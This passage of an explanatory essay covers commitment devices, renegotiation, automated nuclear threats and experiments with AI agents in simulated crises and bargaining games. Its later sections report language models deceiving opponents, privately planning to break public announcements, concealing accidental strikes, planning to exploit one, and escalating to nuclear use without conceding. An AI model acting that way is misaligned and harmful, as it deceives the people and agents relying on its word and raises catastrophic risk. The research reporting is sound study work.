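Nobody in the experiment had to convince a real Alice that Bob's agent cared equally about both threats. She would need to trust this, and even then she would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, this would make her more likely to end up hurting him. But the surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, so she has little reason to resist it. It requires an agent whose goals its owner can set,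 so it wouldn't work for a human leader facing a nuclear threat.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A change to the agents' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would otherwise have behaved, and leaves somebody better off in at least some cases.

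*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that would normally fight over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both keep their odds and avoid the fighting. But they have to agree on the odds, and if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, no lottery will satisfy both.

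DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a form of renegotiation for programs that can read each other. Each agent's ordinary program, which may be as aggressive as its owner likes, sits inside a larger one. The larger program works out what would happen if the two ordinary programs met. If the result would be wasteful, and both larger programs select the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise the ordinary programs act as usual.

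In their example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Each owner has a favourite time that is worth 3 to him and 1 to the other, and a third time is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can agree on the third time instead.

The agents could still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent always does at least as well by being willing to accept a fallback in which every agent gets the least it would receive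 in any efficient outcome. In the division example, the fallback is 3 each.

For renegotiation to work, both sides must be able to read each other's code exactly, recognise a renegotiating program and use the same rule to pick from the overlap. Each must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Rivals who have just tried to bind themselves against each other would find these conditions hard to meet.

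Renegotiation also changes the incentive to bind. If two bound agents get 3 each instead of −100, binding is never worse than staying flexible, so both would always bind and get 3. That is less than the 4.96 they averaged in the dangerous version, but that average required agents that judged each other correctly. The two overconfident agents that each felt 99 per cent sure would get 3 instead of −100. The race to bind would do no harm if renegotiation brought both agents back to 5, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents may fail to improve on the fallback. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, is more optimistic about bargainers who know each other well, and finds that they agree immediately if they can renegotiate.

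Some kinds of renegotiation would stop a threat from deterring an attack. In the original attack example, cancelling the retaliation would move the attacker from −100 to 10 and the defender from −90 to −80. Both would be better off, so an attacker who expected this renegotiation would attack. The programs would have to accept only settlements that left the attacker worse off than if it had held back. If the attacker had to compensate the defender by 20, for example, the attacker would end up with −10 and the defender with −60. Both sides would still avoid the worst outcome, and attacking would still be a mistake. However, the programs would have to agree on who had attacked, which may be in doubt after a false trigger.

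### Automating the signal instead of the harm

A state can also use an automatic rule to send a message and leave the decision to fight to people. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) considers a state that does not yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. The state commits in advance to a rule for what costly action, such as a military exercise, it will take once it knows. The state can still choose whether to fight if an opponent then challenges it.

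A signal of resolve normally has to involve a sacrifice, because otherwise a state that intended to back down would send it too. If such a state would gain 10 by appearing resolute, it must have to give up about 10 to send the signal, or it won't be deterred. With a binding rule there is no danger of imitation, so the signal only needs to be visible, and the state might give up just 0.1 to send it. If the state expects to be resolute 80 per cent of the time, it can signal only when it is weak, so that silence indicates resolve, and give up an average of 0.02.

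The usual alternative to an automatic rule is a public threat that would embarrass the leader if he backed down. Sawada and colleagues find that the public threat works better for the defender if the embarrassment is great enough, though it can trap a country in a war over something it cares little about. If the embarrassment is too small to prevent bluffing, the automatic rule gives the defender a better result with less risk of war.

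Governments already have some of the necessary pieces. The American DEFCON system assigns planned measures to each level of military readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara said the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in readiness, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm could order similar measures, or even use up ammunition without hurting anyone. Two such systems could operate at once without their commitments conflicting, because two countries can both hold exercises.

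Both sides would have to know the rule. An opponent who did not know that an exercise signalled weakness would take it as a sign of strength, and might also mistake it for preparation to attack. The opponent would also have to trust the algorithm's measurement of resolve, although a government that knew it was about to reveal its own weakness would have a strong reason to interfere with the measurement.

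### Binding oneself to hold back

An agent can also commit to not using its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear that powerful AI might give the United States a decisive advantage over its rivals, perhaps even a way to escape nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone knows whether this is possible, but a rival that thought it was might attack before the United States gained the advantage. The United States could lower this risk by binding itself not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

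A penalty for breaking the promise, such as damage to the country's reputation, could make the promise credible. But Patell and Guest argue that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. They add that a new government may want different things, or the same leaders may change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach. A firmer approach, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the threatening action very difficult or impossible. Some of the methods they discuss depend on technology that does not yet exist.

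Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. In the earlier example, only a chance of retaliation above 55 per cent deterred an attacker that feared being struck first. A promise that the attacker only half believed might raise the value of waiting from −50 to −25, which would lower the required chance to 32 per cent.

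Two promises of restraint cannot conflict, since both sides can keep them by doing nothing. But the countries would have to agree on what counts as threatening another's survival, and a rival would need a way to check that the United States had not kept a more dangerous system in reserve.

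## Experiments with automatic threats and with AI models in simulated crises

In theories of commitment, a threat is more believable when nobody can call it off. The American political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this on British citizens and members of parliament in *Delegating Destruction*. They described a nuclear threat that either President Putin or a computer would carry out. They had released the study as a preprint, *Out of the Loop Again*, in May 2025.

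### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

In the first experiment, one group of participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the automatic system was on. A third group read a vaguer threat, which participants found less credible than either of the others.

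Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. The imaginary system is much more dangerous because it would answer a conventional attack with a nuclear one, and would act on a warning alone.

Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support Britain in defying it. They also judged the risk that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back.

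| | Citizens, September 2023 | Citizens, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Threats shown to each person | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear effect (about 39% either way) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear effect | About 9 points lower |
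| Effect on the expected risk of an accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear effect |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat under Putin's control. But 42 to 47 per cent supported defying each threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think many felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia and some thought Russia was bluffing.

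The sentences about who would make the final decision may have exaggerated the contrast, so the second experiment left them out. The automatic threat was still more credible, but the difference in support for defying it was small enough to be due to chance.

The MPs' responses are the hardest to interpret. MPs were less willing to defy the automatic threat, by a margin equivalent to ten or eleven people in a sample of 117, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. MPs who saw both versions may instead have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design.

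Sawada and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device. The citizens' answers support this, but the MPs' estimates do not.

### Fear of accidents

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat, because the other side may back down to avoid one. But a threat gives people a reason to hold back only if holding back makes them safer. Suppose citizens thought that a human-controlled threat carried a 40 per cent chance of nuclear use if NATO defied it and a 10 per cent chance of an accident if NATO did not. Holding back would then lower the danger by 30 percentage points. If automation raised those chances to 52 and 23 per cent, holding back would lower the danger by only 29 points.

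The starting figures are invented, but the increases are close to those in the first experiment. The increases suggest that automation made the whole situation more frightening without giving citizens a stronger reason to comply, unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO backed down.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to harm Russia in the longer term by making people more hostile to the country. They found no significant effect on how threatening citizens considered Russia, or on their support for military spending and nuclear disarmament. Opinions on some of these questions were already so strong that they had little room to change.

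They call automated launch "incredibly dangerous" and stress that their results do not mean any country should adopt it. They worry that some government will be tempted to do so anyway. In War on the Rocks, they warned that an aggressor could use such a system to keep others from helping the country it had invaded.

### From a survey to a crisis

The researchers assigned citizens to the different threats at random, so the first two experiments are good evidence that automation itself changed what people believed. They provide less evidence about what a government would do. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, whereas real ministers would have to judge whether Putin was lying or had kept a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this uncertainty could weaken the threat and leave the question for later research.

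The participants also had nothing at stake. If an MP believed the chance of a nuclear strike was 39 per cent, and weighed the outcomes like the attacker in the earlier numerical example, defying Putin would make sense only if the benefit of success were at least 64 per cent as large as the harm from a strike. Some MPs may have valued success that highly, or put the chance of a strike well below the average. Others may have been expressing loyalty to an ally, and might reconsider with missiles on alert.

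There are still reasons to take the answers seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites generally responded to changes in a scenario much as the public did. Public opinion also limits what leaders can do.

However, the scenario is not a close match for Perimeter. Putin's threat could be deterrent, because he is telling NATO not to attack, or compellent, because he is telling NATO to abandon a promise it has already made. Schwartz and Horowitz say this depends on one's point of view. Perimeter backs a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. People already find such threats fairly believable, so automation may add less to their credibility.

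### AI models play at nuclear war

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied what happens when language models make the threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games allowed up to 40 turns, and in the other twelve the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns.

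The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

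The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini on half.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in all but one of the games (95 per cent) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The figures for each model are below.

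| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The first row probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because Payne counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked actions, a threat against major cities and a final warning, don't involve firing a weapon.

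Only Gemini deliberately chose the all-out war shown in the last row. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

In 21 games, no model made a concession, although the ladder included eight, from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

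### Credible opponents who escalated

Payne argues that when two sides believe each other's threats, this can give both the confidence to escalate rather than make them careful. He bases this argument partly on the three games in which models played copies of themselves.

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
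| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne describes turn 4 of the Claude game as nuclear use, but his own quotations suggest it was only a nuclear signal. On turn 5, one Claude player wrote that both sides had "crossed into nuclear signaling territory" and then chose to launch several tactical strikes. The date for GPT-5.2 cannot refer to nuclear use either, because in 40 turns neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

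So two pairs of highly credible players behaved in opposite ways, and the pair that trusted each other least took the first nuclear step soonest. These results support the claim that credibility does not guarantee restraint, but they do not show that it causes escalation. Each model played only one such game, and the scenarios differed: Claude's involved a rising power challenging a declining one, while GPT-5.2's was a test of alliance leadership.

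The players in Payne's games rated an opponent's credibility by how well its actions matched its signals and whether it followed through on its stated aims. This rating also differs from the probability that the opponent will carry out a threat, because a model could earn a high rating by announcing an invasion and then invading. GPT-5.2 earned a high rating in the games without a deadline by promising restraint and showing it, and its opponents attacked because they believed its promises.

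Claude's reputation was misleading in another way, because it usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low but went further than its signal in 60 to 70 per cent of cases once the crisis became nuclear. An opponent could treat Claude's signals as a minimum, but could not use them to judge what would be safe.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's figures for nuclear use depend heavily on how the game worked. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game outright. A nuclear strike could therefore bring victory. Under the rules, mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

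Another rule limited the effect of threats against cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the Claude game, one player was close to defeat by turn 5, when its opponent launched tactical nuclear strikes. On turn 7, the losing player threatened its opponent's cities. The threat had its full effect because nuclear weapons had already been used, and the losing player won the game as a result.

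Some of the instructions also pushed the models towards nuclear war. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both sides read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne argues that the wording did not determine the results, since three models with the same instructions behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not mean that the overall rate of nuclear use can be treated as a forecast.

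There were no human players for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", only 27 per cent preceded a less aggressive move by the opponent. The other 73 per cent mix failures with successes, because they include cases in which the opponent stayed where it was, which is all a deterrent threat needs to achieve. The analysis also lacks a baseline, and opponents might have become less aggressive just as often without a threat.

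The effect of deadlines is more striking. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and reached that level in all of them. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the two causes. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

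Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence and that newer models may behave differently. He says work on larger tournaments and later models has begun. Some details also need checking. For example, he quotes Gemini on turn 16 of its game against itself, but his table shows that the game lasted nine turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites his study, covers a wider range of decisions, including whether to acquire nuclear weapons and whether to accept arms control.

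### Reputation without commitment

The models in Payne's games could threaten to retaliate but could not bind themselves to do it, because they chose a new action every turn and could ignore anything they had said before. None of the 30 available actions let a model hand control to a machine or fix a response in advance. Each side also saw the other's signal only after both had moved. Payne's study therefore tests reputation rather than hard-coded retaliation.

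The games provide more evidence about false triggers. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected model was told that it had not chosen the action. The instructions prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever told its opponent. Gemini planned to exploit one accident because it had made Gemini look more reckless than it was. Opponents generally treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

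Hard-coded retaliation would have made this worse. In Payne's game, an accident raised an action by one to three steps, and the step above a nuclear threat is a limited nuclear strike, so any accident during a nuclear threat would have caused a nuclear strike. At the middle accident rate of 10 per cent, a player that kept up a nuclear threat for five turns would have had a 41 per cent chance of striking at least once by mistake. If its opponent were programmed to answer every nuclear strike, the threat alone would have carried the same risk of nuclear retaliation.

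### Agents with contracts and deposits

Experimenters have begun to give AI agents ways to commit themselves, but mostly in games about cooperation. One example is the contracts described earlier, which agents negotiated and a program or another model enforced. *CoopEval* (2026) also lets language-model agents design contracts and vote on which to adopt, and compares this with relying on repeated play or reputation. Its contracts reward help rather than punish attacks, by letting a player promise to share its gains with another player that gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate.

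*M3-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to Schelling's house buyer. In one of its tasks, two agents can make a deposit contract with a penalty for breaking it. A separate task, meant to test threats and brinkmanship, is a game of chicken in which the agents communicate and play only once.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) examines how a model responds to an opponent's commitment. In one version, the model reads that its opponent has signed a binding legal agreement, with significant penalties, to take a certain action. In another, the opponent has only sent a message saying what it intends to do. Comparing the two can show whether a model treats a bound opponent differently from one that has only stated its intention. But the model learns of the agreement from the prompt, not from the opponent, so the comparison does not test whether one agent could convince another that it is bound.

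Commitment does not always help, even in cooperative games. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which studies agents that can choose whether to bind themselves before acting, notes that a one-sided, unconditional commitment cannot produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, if one agent binds itself to cooperate, the other can defect and get 5 instead of 3. A conditional commitment can solve this, as Tennenholtz's program did.

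An agent's word is a poor substitute for a device that binds it. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, models sometimes broke their public announcements, and in the conditions with the most deception, they had privately planned more than 90 per cent of these breaches. Because models disagreed about whether announcements were binding, some earned less than others from the start, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds.

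*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports a similar problem with promises that the models had not made themselves. The researchers wrote each model's public announcement and then let the model choose its action in private. Models readily broke these promises when it benefited them. An owner who announces that his agent will retaliate puts it in much the same position, because the agent has to carry out a threat that someone else made.

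Messages between agents can still be useful when they aren't binding. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares games with and without messages, including Snowdrift, a version of chicken. In the games with messages, the agents could tell each other their plans before each round but didn't have to follow them. In Snowdrift, two players who both yield get 3 each. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0.

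A real commitment device would turn this game into a commitment race. The first agent to visibly bind itself to standing firm would get 5, but if both agents bound themselves at the same time, each would get 0.
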